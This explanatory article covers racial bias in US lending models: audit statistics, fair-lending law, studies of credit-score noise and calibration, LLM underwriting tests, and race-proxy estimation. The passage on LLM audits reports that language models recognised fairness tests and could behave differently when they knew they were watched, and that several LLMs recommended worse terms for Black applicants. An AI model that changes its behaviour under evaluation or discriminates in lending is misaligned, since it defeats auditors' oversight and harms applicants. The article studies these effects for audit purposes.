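# Audits and subsidies as remedies for bias in lending models

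## How lending models come to disadvantage a group, and the two remedies

A lending model is a statistical formula that uses what a lender knows about an applicant to estimate the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. In the United States, most of these estimates start from a credit score. Three private credit bureaus collect records of most consumer loans, and scoring firms use those records to rank people by risk. The Fair Isaac Corporation introduced the first credit score in 1958 and the FICO score in 1989. VantageScore, its main rival, followed in 2006. *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) reports that the amount a person can borrow and the interest rate depend mostly on the score, even when a house or a car secures the loan.

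Credit scores differ widely between groups. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. It found an average score in 2020 of 719 for White, 670 for Hispanic and 621 for Black individuals, although scoring formulas do not use race. There are two broad remedies. One is to audit the model, meaning test whether it treats groups unequally, after which the lender can change it. The other is for a government or another funder to subsidize loans that the lender would otherwise refuse. The gap has several causes, and whether either remedy works depends on them.

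### One application

Suppose a woman with one credit card and no other loans applies for a mortgage. The lender gets her file from a credit bureau and asks her for her income, her debts and the price of the house. Her credit score is based only on the file. According to Fair Isaac, payment history explains about 35% of the variation in scores, amounts owed 30%, length of credit history 15%, and new credit and the mix of loan types 10% each. The score doesn't use race, sex, marital status, salary or occupation.

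The score ranks her risk of falling at least 90 days behind on any debt within two years. The industry divides the scale into bands. In the files that Albanesi and Vamossy studied, 6% of borrowers in the Prime band (661 to 780) defaulted in this sense, compared with 44% in the Subprime band (500 to 600).

Next the lender compares the applicant's estimated risk with a threshold. Say it earns 4 cents on each dollar if she repays and loses 40 cents if she defaults, the loss rate that Blattner and Nelson (2021) assume for mortgages in *How Costly is Noise?*. If p is her probability of default, the lender breaks even when 4 × (1 − p) = 40 × p, or when p is about 9%. At any higher risk it expects to lose money and refuses the loan. If it charges enough to earn 8 cents, the break-even risk rises to about 17%. Approval therefore depends on price, and one lender may refuse applicants from a group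 with low scores while another charges them high rates.

### Why results differ between groups

Part of the gap in approval rates reflects a real difference in missed payments. Bakker and colleagues found that at age 30, 73% of Black and 36% of White individuals had a delinquency of 90 days or more on their credit report, most often for something like a phone or electricity bill. Differences in income and wealth accounted for at most 10% to 35% of the gaps between groups. Even a perfectly accurate model with a single threshold would approve a smaller share of Black applicants, and the other causes add to this gap.

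The plainest is a risk estimate that is wrong for one group. Calibration is agreement between predicted and actual default rates, checked here within each group, and scores can fail that check badly. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black, 47% of White and 39% of Asian individuals became delinquent in the next four years, according to Bakker and colleagues. So an Asian applicant with that score is a better risk than a White applicant with the same score, and gets no credit for it. For Black applicants the error runs the other way. The score understates the gap in delinquency, and a lender that corrected for this would approve fewer of them. (These are delinquencies on any obligation, so the figures do not give the default rate on a new loan.)

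A risk estimate can also be right on average for a group but inaccurate for each person in it. This happens with thin files, which are credit records with too little history to estimate risk precisely. In an article from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI, Laura Blattner gives the example of someone with one credit card who never had a mortgage.

Noise of this kind hurts good borrowers because a careful lender adjusts a noisy score toward the average. Suppose applicants' credit quality averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the lender approves anyone whose quality it estimates above 1. If errors follow a bell curve, the lender's best estimate is the score divided by one plus the variance of the score's error. An applicant who scores 2 with an error standard deviation of 0.5 has an estimated quality of 1.6 and gets the loan. Another applicant with the same score but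 an error standard deviation 2.2 times as large, or 1.1, has an estimated quality of 0.9 and is rejected.

Such errors persist because a lender never sees repayment results for the loans it refuses. A bank that turns down everyone with fewer than two accounts never learns how many of them would have paid. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (Bouyamourn and Tolbert, 2026) presents a formal model of these missing outcomes, in which a mainstream bank refuses a creditworthy group indefinitely because it starts out overestimating how much the group's repayments vary.

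Some differences in price have nothing to do with risk. Two borrowers with the same record can pay different rates because one compared offers and the other took the first. Bouyamourn and Tolbert quote research by Patrick Bayer and colleagues, who found Black and Hispanic borrowers concentrated at high-cost lenders even when their credit records were fairly clean. Bouyamourn and Tolbert also tabulated 2024 mortgage data and found that, among approved borrowers with complete data, Black borrowers paid 0.85 percentage points above the benchmark rate and White borrowers paid 0.62. The comparison does not control for credit scores, so it cannot show how much of the difference is due to risk.

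Finally, some obstacles lie outside the model. A bank that advertises in only some neighborhoods gets few applications from the others, and an applicant who earns cash may have no payslips to send. The 2024 data, which cover 431,551 applications for home-purchase loans, give some idea of how incomplete paperwork relates to refusals. Income was missing for 2.3% of Black applicants and 1.2% of White applicants. Lenders refused 57.6% of Black applicants with missing income and 26.1% of those with complete data; for White applicants, the figures were 23.1% and 9.8%. Bouyamourn and Tolbert stress that the rise is larger for Black applicants, which is true in percentage points, but the refusal rate slightly more than doubles in both groups. Either way, Black applicants are at a disadvantage because their information is missing about twice as often.

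### How much noise matters

The best-known measurement of noise in credit scores is a 2021 study by Blattner and Nelson. They merged TransUnion credit files for 50 million anonymous consumers, covering 2009 to 2017, with property records, data on lenders and a marketing dataset. They used a version of Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) to estimate from names and addresses who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. Then they checked how well a person's VantageScore at the time of a mortgage application predicted default over the next two years.

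A refused applicant has no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson looked at the applicant's other debts. Most people who fail to get a mortgage still have a credit card or a car loan, and their credit file shows whether they keep up with it. Blattner and Nelson measured the credit score's accuracy by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the score ranks a random non-defaulter above a random defaulter. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

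To test whether the accuracy gap arose because a single model fitted mostly to White borrowers suited other people badly, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 variables from the credit file. They fitted a separate model for each group, and in another test reweighted the data so that the groups counted equally. Neither step changed the gap much. Differences in the credit files explained far more, accounting for roughly half of the gap. Minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts, and the AUC for people with so few accounts was 0.72, compared with 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Past defaults and the lack of a mortgage also made scores less informative.

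To estimate how many refusals noisy scores cause, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how borrowers at the edge of approval repay. They looked at the extra loans that banks make to such borrowers just before examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law under which regulators assess banks' lending in poorer areas. Using those borrowers' repayment in their model of the lender's decision, they estimated that the noise in scores, measured by its standard deviation, was 2.2 times as high for minority applicants as for others. If scores were equally precise for both groups and everyone's actual risk stayed the same, minority approvals would rise by 8 percentage points from a base of about 35%, which is about half the gap.

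For low-income applicants the gain was only 0.8 points, partly because better information also reveals that some applicants lenders now approve are bad risks. The estimate for this group is also less certain, because the exams shifted lending to it less reliably. All of these results come from simulations of a perfectly competitive market, but they show that noise alone can substantially reduce a group's access to credit. Blattner and Nelson warned that the problem, which they called hysteresis, may perpetuate itself, because people who cannot borrow build no credit record and so their next score is noisy too.

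Later work disputes Blattner and Nelson's conclusion that more advanced prediction technology cannot fix the noise. Albanesi and Vamossy trained a machine-learning model on Experian files from a panel of one million households, using the same kind of information as a conventional score, and raised the average AUC from about 0.85 to 0.91. Accuracy improved most for young, low-income and minority borrowers, because the model handled thin and otherwise poor files better. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Blattner and Nelson's own models only matched the accuracy of the commercial score. Their tests show that fitting each group separately gains little, but they do not rule out a stronger model for everybody. Better modeling probably recovers some of the information in a thin file, and the rest of the improvement probably has to come from new data.

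Bakker and colleagues agree with Blattner and Nelson that scores are less accurate for people with thin files, and least accurate for those in their early to mid twenties, who have had little time to build a record. But they report calibration error, and contrast this with the 2024 version of Blattner and Nelson's study, which finds none among mortgage applicants.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

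The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate based on race, sex, marital status and certain other characteristics, known as protected attributes. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected attribute. Before the Act, for example, some lenders made single women find a male co-signer for a mortgage. The Act also prohibits scoring models that use race as an input, even if the builder only wants more accurate estimates.

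A neutral-looking practice has a disparate impact if it produces unequal results and either lacks a sufficient business justification or has a less discriminatory alternative. A rule against lending to anyone with under ten years of credit history might be an example. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) describes how a claim proceeds. The plaintiff identifies a specific practice and shows that it disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender can answer that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can then reply that the lender refused to use a less discriminatory alternative. For a lending model, this means a model that serves the lender's purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups.

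A common statistic for the first step of a disparate-impact case is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by that of the comparison group. The ratio comes from employment law, where 0.8 is often the benchmark. Blattner and Nelson's approval rates, about 35% for minority applicants and over 50% for others, give a ratio of 0.7 at most. However, courts generally want a comparison of qualified applicants, and as of 2022 nobody had won a disparate-impact case against a credit score. A federal rule in effect since July 21, 2026 removes the disparate-impact doctrine from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports a lawsuit against the change.

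### Audits and subsidies

An audit is a systematic test of whether a lending model treats groups unequally. It can be run by the lender or by an outside regulator, monitor or researcher. The auditor compares groups on approvals, prices or the accuracy of the risk estimates. If a gap lacks a good reason, the lender can refit the model, drop a variable or move a threshold. These steps require knowing, or guessing, who belongs to which group, which raises privacy concerns. For mortgages, federal law makes lenders record race and sex. For most other loans, Kumar and colleagues explain, Regulation B forbids lenders to ask, with an exception for voluntary self-testing that few lenders use.

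A subsidy changes what a loan is worth to the lender without changing the model. It may be a payment, a loss guarantee, cheap capital or regulatory credit. In the mortgage example above, a guarantee that covers half the lender's loss cuts that loss from 40 cents on the dollar to 20 and raises the highest risk the lender will accept from 9% to about 17%, without charging the borrower more. Federal Housing Administration insurance already works roughly like this, by covering lenders when borrowers default. The extra loans also produce repayment records that the lender lacked, which is why Bouyamourn and Tolbert think a subsidy can be temporary.

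They also write that audits could correct bias, but that subsidies "can avoid privacy hurdles and scale faster". This claim comes after their theorem that the subsidy ends after a finite time, which concerns neither audits nor privacy. They offer no argument for the comparison, but cite a survey by the economists Bo Cowgill and Catherine Tucker, *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias* (2019).

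The survey does not support the claim. Its policy section covers rules about a model's inputs, transparency and experiments, but does not discuss subsidies to lenders or how fast they would grow. Cowgill and Tucker do object to forced disclosure of algorithms, because it can help rivals collude or copy and help outsiders game or hack the system. Those objections concern trade secrets and security, not borrowers' privacy.

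Two of the survey's arguments bear on the choice between these remedies. Cowgill and Tucker want governments to regulate outcomes and leave the methods to firms, as a carbon tax does with pollution. A ban on a sensitive variable regulates methods, and a model can offset the ban by putting more weight on correlated variables. They cite an experiment on "ban the box" rules, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Employers responded by discriminating more on traits correlated with a record, including race. In lending, this is an argument against lists of permitted inputs. It is compatible with an audit that compares approvals and defaults, and with a subsidy that pays for each loan to an underserved group.

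Cowgill and Tucker also expect firms to return to human judgment if inspectors look only at algorithms. A person's decisions are harder to test than a model's, so a firm that fears inspection can let people decide. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm over worries about bias against women, and reportedly went back to human screeners without publicly comparing the two. A bank could do the same with loan officers, whose personal discretion was one of the problems that led to the 1974 Act. Audits would therefore have to cover loan officers too. Cowgill and Tucker favor experiments that compare selection processes by their results. A lender would randomly assign applicants to the old process or the new one, then compare who gets a loan and who repays. This would test loan officers and models in the same way, without anyone needing to see the code.

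## What an audit of a lending model measures

An experiment of that kind needs a willing lender, and it takes years to learn who repays. Most auditors instead study decisions that a lender has already made. They commonly use five tests, and a model can pass one and fail another. The tests compare groups on approval rates, average prices, the treatment of similar applicants, the accuracy of risk estimates, and profit.

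### Approval rates and average prices

The simplest measure is the adverse impact ratio. If a lender approves 60% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants, the ratio is 42 ÷ 60, or 0.70. The auditor needs only the decisions and each applicant's group.

Interest rates and risk scores vary along a scale, so auditors compare them using the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation across all applicants. If one group pays 22% on average, another pays 20%, and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, the standardized mean difference is 0.40. The difference can be zero even if half of a group pays too much and the other half too little.

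The law firm Relman Colfax used both measures as the independent monitor of Upstart, an online platform that arranges consumer loans for partner banks. The firm's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) counts a gap as large enough to matter if the adverse impact ratio is below 0.90 or the standardized mean difference is above 0.30. The firm chose 0.90 over the 0.80 used in employment law partly because a lender can adjust an automated model and predict the effect more easily than an employer can with a hiring procedure.

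Upstart's model predicts an applicant's chances of default and early repayment, turns them into an interest rate, and rejects the applicant if that rate is above every eligible bank's maximum. Relman Colfax tested each step on applicants from the first quarter of 2021. Black and female applicants had lower approval rates than White and male applicants, but only the Black-to-White ratio fell below 0.90. Hispanic, Asian and older applicants had favorable ratios. No gap in interest rates or predicted risk exceeded 0.30.

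These results depend on which applicants and loan terms the audit compared. Relman Colfax gave every applicant the same loan amount and term, so that differences in what people asked for would not affect the result. It also left out applicants who failed every partner bank's minimum requirements, since Upstart's model never assessed them. Excluding them isolates the model, but an audit of how the whole platform treats people would have to include them. The exclusion probably made little difference in this case, because the mix of groups was very similar with and without those applicants.

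The main objection to both measures is that they ignore creditworthiness. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that a low approval rate or a high interest rate may reflect higher risk. Relman Colfax leaves risk out on purpose, because a standard credit variable can cause a gap even when another variable would predict default just as well and cause a smaller gap. An auditor who adjusts for the first variable will never look for the second. The firm treats a low ratio as a reason to investigate and says explicitly that it does not establish a violation.

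The adverse impact ratio also makes gaps in denial rates look small when a lender approves most applicants. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 denial rates for conventional home-purchase loans of 16.6% for Black applicants and 5.8% for non-Hispanic White applicants. If all the applicants who weren't denied were approved, the ratio is 83.4 ÷ 94.2, or 0.89. That passes the 0.8 benchmark, although lenders denied Black applicants nearly three times as often.

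### How many applicants a test needs

A gap can also arise by chance. Auditors usually call a gap statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. They also want enough applicants to have a good chance, often 80%, of detecting a real gap. For approval rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

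The 7.85 in the sample-size formula comes from using a 5% significance level and 80% power. To detect a difference between approval rates of 60% and 55%, an auditor needs about 1,530 applicants per group. For 60% and 42%, about 120 per group are enough. Small lenders can easily have too few applicants. If a lender has 10,000 applicants, of whom 500 are Black, an audit would often miss a gap of less than about 6 percentage points.

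Very large lenders have the opposite problem. With 500,000 applicants in each group, even a gap of 0.2 percentage points is statistically significant, though few people would care about it. Relman Colfax therefore requires a gap to be both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Approval rates of 60% and 55% give a ratio of 0.92, so the firm would not search for a better model because of a gap that size, however many applicants there were.

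### Regression with risk controls

An auditor can account for creditworthiness by using a regression to estimate the gap between applicants with the same credit score, income, debts and so on. For this, the auditor needs the lender's risk variables as well as its decisions.

Most evidence of this kind concerns mortgages. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential application data and found that measurable risk explained most of the racial gaps in denials, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points unexplained. Using recommendations from government underwriting software that does not use race, they also showed that risk factors missing from their data explained at least part of the remainder. By contrast, *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* reports that minority borrowers had less access to loans than otherwise identical White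 borrowers, even with the same bank and loan officer, while differences in cost were close to zero. The disagreement is hard to settle because researchers can judge whether borrowers are identical only on the variables they have.

Leaving out a risk factor can make a regression overstate or understate discrimination. Coots and colleagues consider this a bigger danger with online lenders, whose models may use thousands of proprietary variables.

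Controlling for every variable can also hide an unfair rule. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with less than ten years of credit history, and this rule excludes twice as many Black applicants as White ones. The lender treats applicants with equally long histories alike, so a regression that controls for length of history will find no racial gap, whether or not the rule has any business value. The same is true of any model that does not use race, once the auditor controls for everything the model does use. Regression is a good way to check whether loan officers treat similar people differently, but not whether an automated model's rules are fair.

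### Calibration and default rates

A calibration test checks whether the model's predictions are accurate for each group. The auditor takes borrowers with the same predicted risk and counts how many in each group default. If the model predicts a 10% default rate for 1,000 Black borrowers and 130 of them default, it understates their risk. The auditor needs the predictions, the repayment records and each borrower's group. The test does not directly measure the model's accuracy for applicants the lender refused.

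A model can pass this test and still shut out a group's best borrowers, as can happen when credit files are thin. If half of a group has a 2% risk of default and the other half 18%, a model that assigns everyone 10% is perfectly calibrated, but a lender with a cutoff of 9% refuses them all. An auditor would notice this only by measuring accuracy within the group.

An auditor who lacks the model's predictions can't tell from default rates alone whether the lender applied a looser cutoff to one group. Suppose a lender estimates everyone's risk perfectly and approves anyone below 10%. In one group, half the approved borrowers have a 2% risk and half have an 8% risk, so 5% default. In another group, a quarter have a 2% risk and three quarters have an 8% risk, so 6.5% default. The second group defaults more often even though both faced the same cutoff.

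Discrimination in approvals affects people close to the cutoff, but a default rate averages over everyone approved, including people any lender would approve. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

### Comparing profit across groups

The economist Gary Becker proposed testing for bias by comparing a lender's profits on loans to different groups. If a lender sets each borrower's interest rate to match the risk, riskier borrowers pay more, and the extra interest offsets the extra losses. Loans to different groups should then be about equally profitable. Higher profits on loans to one group suggest that the lender charges its members too much for their risk.

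This test works only if prices follow risk. If everyone in the example above paid the same rate, loans to the second group would earn less even without discrimination, because more of them default. The test therefore suits online personal loans, where the price varies by borrower, better than a product with a single price.

Coots and colleagues applied the test to a large US fintech platform, where software makes all approval and pricing decisions. They had data on 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, including each borrower's monthly repayments and all the variables in the lender's risk model. The platform had estimated race from names and addresses, and sex from first names. For each group, the researchers added up the payments and calculated the annual return, which is the interest rate at which the repayments are worth exactly what the lender paid out.

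| Group | Average interest rate (APR) | Default rate | Annual return to lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |

Black and Hispanic borrowers paid about the same rate, but Black borrowers defaulted more often. Men and women also paid about the same, though men defaulted more often. Relative to their risk, then, Black borrowers and men got favorable prices, and women paid too much.

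One possible explanation is that the lender dislikes risk and wants a higher return from riskier borrowers. It did set higher targets for riskier loans, but its average targets for Black and male borrowers were among the highest, so a dislike of risk would have produced the opposite pattern.

Another possible explanation for the gaps is that men and Black borrowers shop around more and accept only good offers. To check this, Coots and colleagues used 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first requested. The gaps remained, but this check is weaker than the others because it predicts returns for later applicants from the repayments of the 2019 borrowers.

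They favor poor calibration as the explanation. The lender refused to share its risk score, so they built a substitute from the same variables, without race or sex. The substitute clearly underestimated risk for Black borrowers, slightly overestimated it for women, and was about right for the other groups. The lender's own model probably makes similar errors, because among borrowers who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. The error for Black borrowers is in the same direction as the one Bakker and colleagues found in ordinary credit scores.

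When Coots and colleagues added race and sex to the substitute model, the calibration errors disappeared. The AUC, a measure of overall accuracy, rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, so a lender that looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the problem. Under the corrected model, approvals would fall by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 for men, and rise by about 1.5 for women and 1 for the other racial groups. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.3 for men. Correcting the errors found in this audit would therefore reduce Black applicants' access to credit, although some people may hope that an audit would widen it.

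The law forbids this correction as disparate treatment. Coots and colleagues argue that leaving the error uncorrected could be disparate impact, since courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a reason for such gaps. The 2026 change to Regulation B weakens that argument but keeps the ban on using race. A lender could legally look for new variables that account for the difference, but nobody knows which ones would work or whether a lender could collect them.

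The audit covers only prices, so a lender that refused Black applicants at random and charged the rest correctly would pass. The substitute model learned from funded loans, and its errors could be different among refused applicants. Errors in inferred race mix the groups together, which may make the true gaps larger than the measured ones. These loans ran from 2019 into 2022, so some of the difference in returns could reflect how the pandemic affected each group's income, which no lender could have priced in advance. Comparing returns is still a useful first check because it needs only repayment records and each borrower's group.

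### What different auditors can see

A lender's internal team has the most access to the model and its data. It can see every application, prediction, refusal and repayment, and it can rerun the model with a variable removed. But the lender also decides what to test and what to publish. Upstart's internal results for early 2021 showed a gap for Black applicants that was large enough to matter by Relman Colfax's standard. Upstart reported that its tests had found no unlawful discrimination. That could be true, since a gap is not by itself a violation, but an outsider who saw only that report would not know about the gap.

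A regulator can demand information from a lender, but that information may depend on the lender's own calculations. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, had Upstart follow a plan that required it to report significant changes to its model in advance, provide technical documents, and test the model for adverse impact and for accuracy by group. Upstart ran these tests itself and gave the CFPB the results.

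An appointed monitor can choose the tests. Under the agreement published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), a civil rights organization, Relman Colfax had to review the data Upstart held and then decide which tests were appropriate. Relman Colfax had much more access to the model than outsiders normally do, but it did not examine marketing or loan servicing. It also could not tell whether the model was combining variables that look harmless separately into a proxy for race.

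Upstart updated its model before Relman Colfax had finished analyzing the previous version, according to the firm's 2022 report. A slow audit of a model that changes often may describe a version the lender no longer uses.

Outsiders have the least access to a lending model, but they can start an inquiry. Relman Colfax's final report (2024) traces its monitorship of Upstart to a February 2020 study by the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group. The study concluded that people who had attended colleges serving mainly minority students paid more than similar applicants who had attended other colleges. Upstart disputed this, senators wrote to the company, and talks with advocacy groups led to the appointment of a monitor. Relman Colfax took no position on the study, which was done without access to the model.

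Outsiders can also study mortgage lending through the public records that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. In *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data*, García and Garriga (2026) analyzed more than 30 million applications from these files, enough to detect small gaps. But the public files leave out credit scores, so a larger sample cannot show whether differences in risk explain a gap.

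### Tests with invented applicants

An auditor who can submit applications from outside the lender can also write two that differ only in a sign of race, such as the applicant's name, and compare the answers. Any consistent difference must come from that sign. The auditor doesn't need to know the race of any real person or wait for loans to mature. This test measures disparate treatment. It is of little use for a conventional scoring model, which never reads the name, but much more useful for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they respond to everything in the text.

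In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) tested LLMs as mortgage underwriters. They made six versions of each of 1,000 real applications from 2022, labeling the applicant Black or White and assigning a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They had calculated that 962 applications per group would be enough to detect a difference of 3.7 percentage points in approvals. In the August 2025 version of the study, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones, and recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher.

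The gaps were wider for weaker applications. At a credit score of about 654, the approval gap reached 13.3 points and the interest rate gap reached 0.47 points. On an average loan, that higher rate would add about $35,700 in interest over 30 years. Bowen and colleagues tested eight LLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and all of them recommended higher rates for Black applicants.

Stating race outright is unrealistic, so the researchers also tested weaker signals. Distinctively Black names lowered approvals by 1.3 percentage points and raised interest rates by 0.10 percentage points. Placing the applicant in the state's city with the highest Black share of residents, rather than the lowest, raised interest rates by 0.06 percentage points and had no clear effect on approvals. When race was stated and the prompt told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the interest-rate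 gap shrank by 60%. A prompt that cited fair-lending laws worked less well.

Bowen and colleagues argue that the higher rates make no business sense, because Black and White borrowers had similar delinquency rates in a separate set of 1,000 real loans. This evidence is thin, because slides by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) put the difference at 1.1 percentage points with a standard error of 4.2, so the true difference could be anywhere from about −7 to 9 points. The experiment still shows that the LLMs changed their answers because of race, whatever the borrowers' actual risk.

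Newer tests give mixed results. Agarwal and colleagues used 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied, all from neighborhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They made a second version of each, replacing the neighborhood's minority share and relative income with those of a nearby, mostly White area with similar relative income. Three of four small open models denied the original versions more often. In the most extreme case, a model denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic areas of New York, but 34.0% of the same applications with data from mostly White areas.

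The fourth model, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap in decisions. But when it denied both versions of an application, it usually listed more reasons for the one from the minority area. An audit of approvals alone would have missed this difference, which matters because applicants use the reasons to decide what to fix before they apply again. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably help and sometimes made the gaps larger, so Bowen and colleagues' prompt may not work on other models. These denial rates do not describe ordinary applicants, because a real lender had already rejected every application in the sample.

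Larger and more recent models did better in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026). Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and varied only the names. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. For lending, the test was sensitive enough to rule out a bias in 1-to-5 ratings as large as one an earlier study found in decisions about charitable aid, but it was not sensitive enough to do so when the models ranked applicants against each other.

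The models could also detect that they were being tested. When given identical applications under different names, they always ranked the applications equally, and when asked later what the request was for, they described it as a fairness test 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran reduced this to 2% by hiding the comparison among applications of varying quality. An auditor who sends obvious pairs may learn only how a model behaves when it recognizes a test. Auditors also need to vary the order of applications, because being listed first improved an applicant's ranking by 0.11 places, at least as much as any measured effect of race.

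Equal approval rates may not rule out bias inside a lending model. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave an LLM matched mortgage applications with Black- and White-associated names and found no bias in its approval rates. But the two sets of names produced different internal states, and amplifying these could change the model's decisions. An auditor who can only submit applications cannot find this kind of hidden association, because finding it requires access to the model's internal workings.

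## Where auditors get data on race and sex

An auditor has to know each applicant's race or sex, except in tests with invented applicants. In the United States, lenders' records contain this information for most mortgages but rarely for other consumer loans.

### What lenders must and may not ask

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 at first required lenders to report only where they made or bought home loans. In 1989, Congress required them to report applicants' race, sex and income too. Regulators use these records to decide which lenders to investigate, and plaintiffs use them to support discrimination claims, according to Taylor (2011) in *Proving Racial Discrimination and Monitoring Fair Lending Compliance*.

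The mortgage records are incomplete. The CFPB's *Home Mortgage Disclosure (Regulation C) Adjustment to Asset-Size Exemption Threshold* exempts banks and credit unions with assets of $59 million or less from collecting data in 2026. Applicants can also decline to state their race or sex. Fortune's *Banks are omitting data about race from home loans* (2024) reports a finding by the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, a nonprofit, that more than 12% of borrowers do not state their race. The coalition now drops those borrowers when it calculates each race's share of loans, so the shares are accurate only if people who decline resemble people who answer. If 12% of a group's applicants leave the question blank and a lender approves 80% of the rest, the group's true approval rate could be from 70% to 82%.

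The coalition also found that 90% of loans sold to other companies lose their race data. The original lender should still have its own record, so this mostly makes it harder to audit the buyers.

For credit cards, car loans, personal loans and most other credit, Regulation B forbids lenders from asking about race, color, religion, national origin or sex. The ban keeps this information from the people who decide on loans, but Taylor argues that it also prevents regulators from checking systematically for discrimination. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the regulation at the time, considered lifting the ban in 1995 and 1998 but kept it both times. Lifting it would have allowed lenders to collect the data but not required them to.

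A lender may still ask as part of a self-test, a study of its own compliance. Under the CFPB's guide for its examiners, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), the lender must design the study specifically to check compliance, and the study must produce information not available in its loan files. The results are then privileged, so neither a regulator nor an applicant can use them in a case under the Act. To keep the privilege, the lender must take corrective action if the results show that a violation is more likely than not.

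The privilege does not cover loan files or anything derived from them, so it probably does not cover estimates of race based on the names and addresses in those files. It could cover a survey that asks applicants their race, because the files do not contain the answers.

Lenders have little incentive to use this exception, because they break no rule by not asking about race, and asking may reveal a problem they then have to fix. Taylor quotes a Federal Reserve official who told Congress in 2008 that hardly any lender was collecting race data for self-tests.

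Lenders still test their models. Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026). Everyone they interviewed at a lender covered by the law described a team responsible for fair lending. One common check is to look for variables that correlate closely with a protected attribute. Outside mortgages, lenders usually have to estimate that attribute first.

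### The delayed rule for small-business loans

Section 1071 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act also requires lenders to collect and report demographic data on applications from small businesses and from businesses owned by women or minorities, but no lender has had to comply yet. The CFPB issued a rule in 2023, lenders challenged it in court, and the agency replaced it with a narrower version on May 1, 2026. That version, *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), sets a compliance date of January 1, 2028.

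| | 2023 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders covered | At least 100 covered loans a year, two years running | At least 1,000 covered loans a year, two years running |
| Definition of a small business | Revenue of $5 million or less | Revenue of $1 million or less |
| Farm loans, merchant cash advances and small-dollar loans | Covered | Not covered |
| Loan prices and reasons for denial | Collected | Not collected |

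An auditor will be able to use the 2026 rule's data to compare approval rates but not interest rates. The CFPB says the data leave out some legitimate measures of credit risk, so an auditor will be able to use them to decide where to investigate, but not to determine whether there is a good reason for a gap in approval rates.

The CFPB argues that a modest start will produce better data, and points out that mortgage reporting also grew gradually. It estimates that the changes will save lenders $166 million to $181 million a year. The Government Accountability Office (2026), in a report to Congress with the same title as the rule, notes that the CFPB also acknowledges the changes will leave less data for enforcing fair-lending law.

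Outside researchers will have to wait longer than regulators for the data. The CFPB plans to propose how to publish it, and what to remove for privacy, probably after collecting a full year of data. Records of individual applications are therefore unlikely to become public before 2029.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

Without recorded race, auditors usually turn to the proxy method, BISG. Researchers developed it to study racial disparities in health care, and regulators later adopted it for lending. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

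P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

To estimate the probability that an applicant belongs to a given race, the auditor multiplies two numbers. The first is the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to that race, which comes from a Census Bureau table. The second is the share of all people of that race who live in the applicant's area. The auditor does this for each race, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

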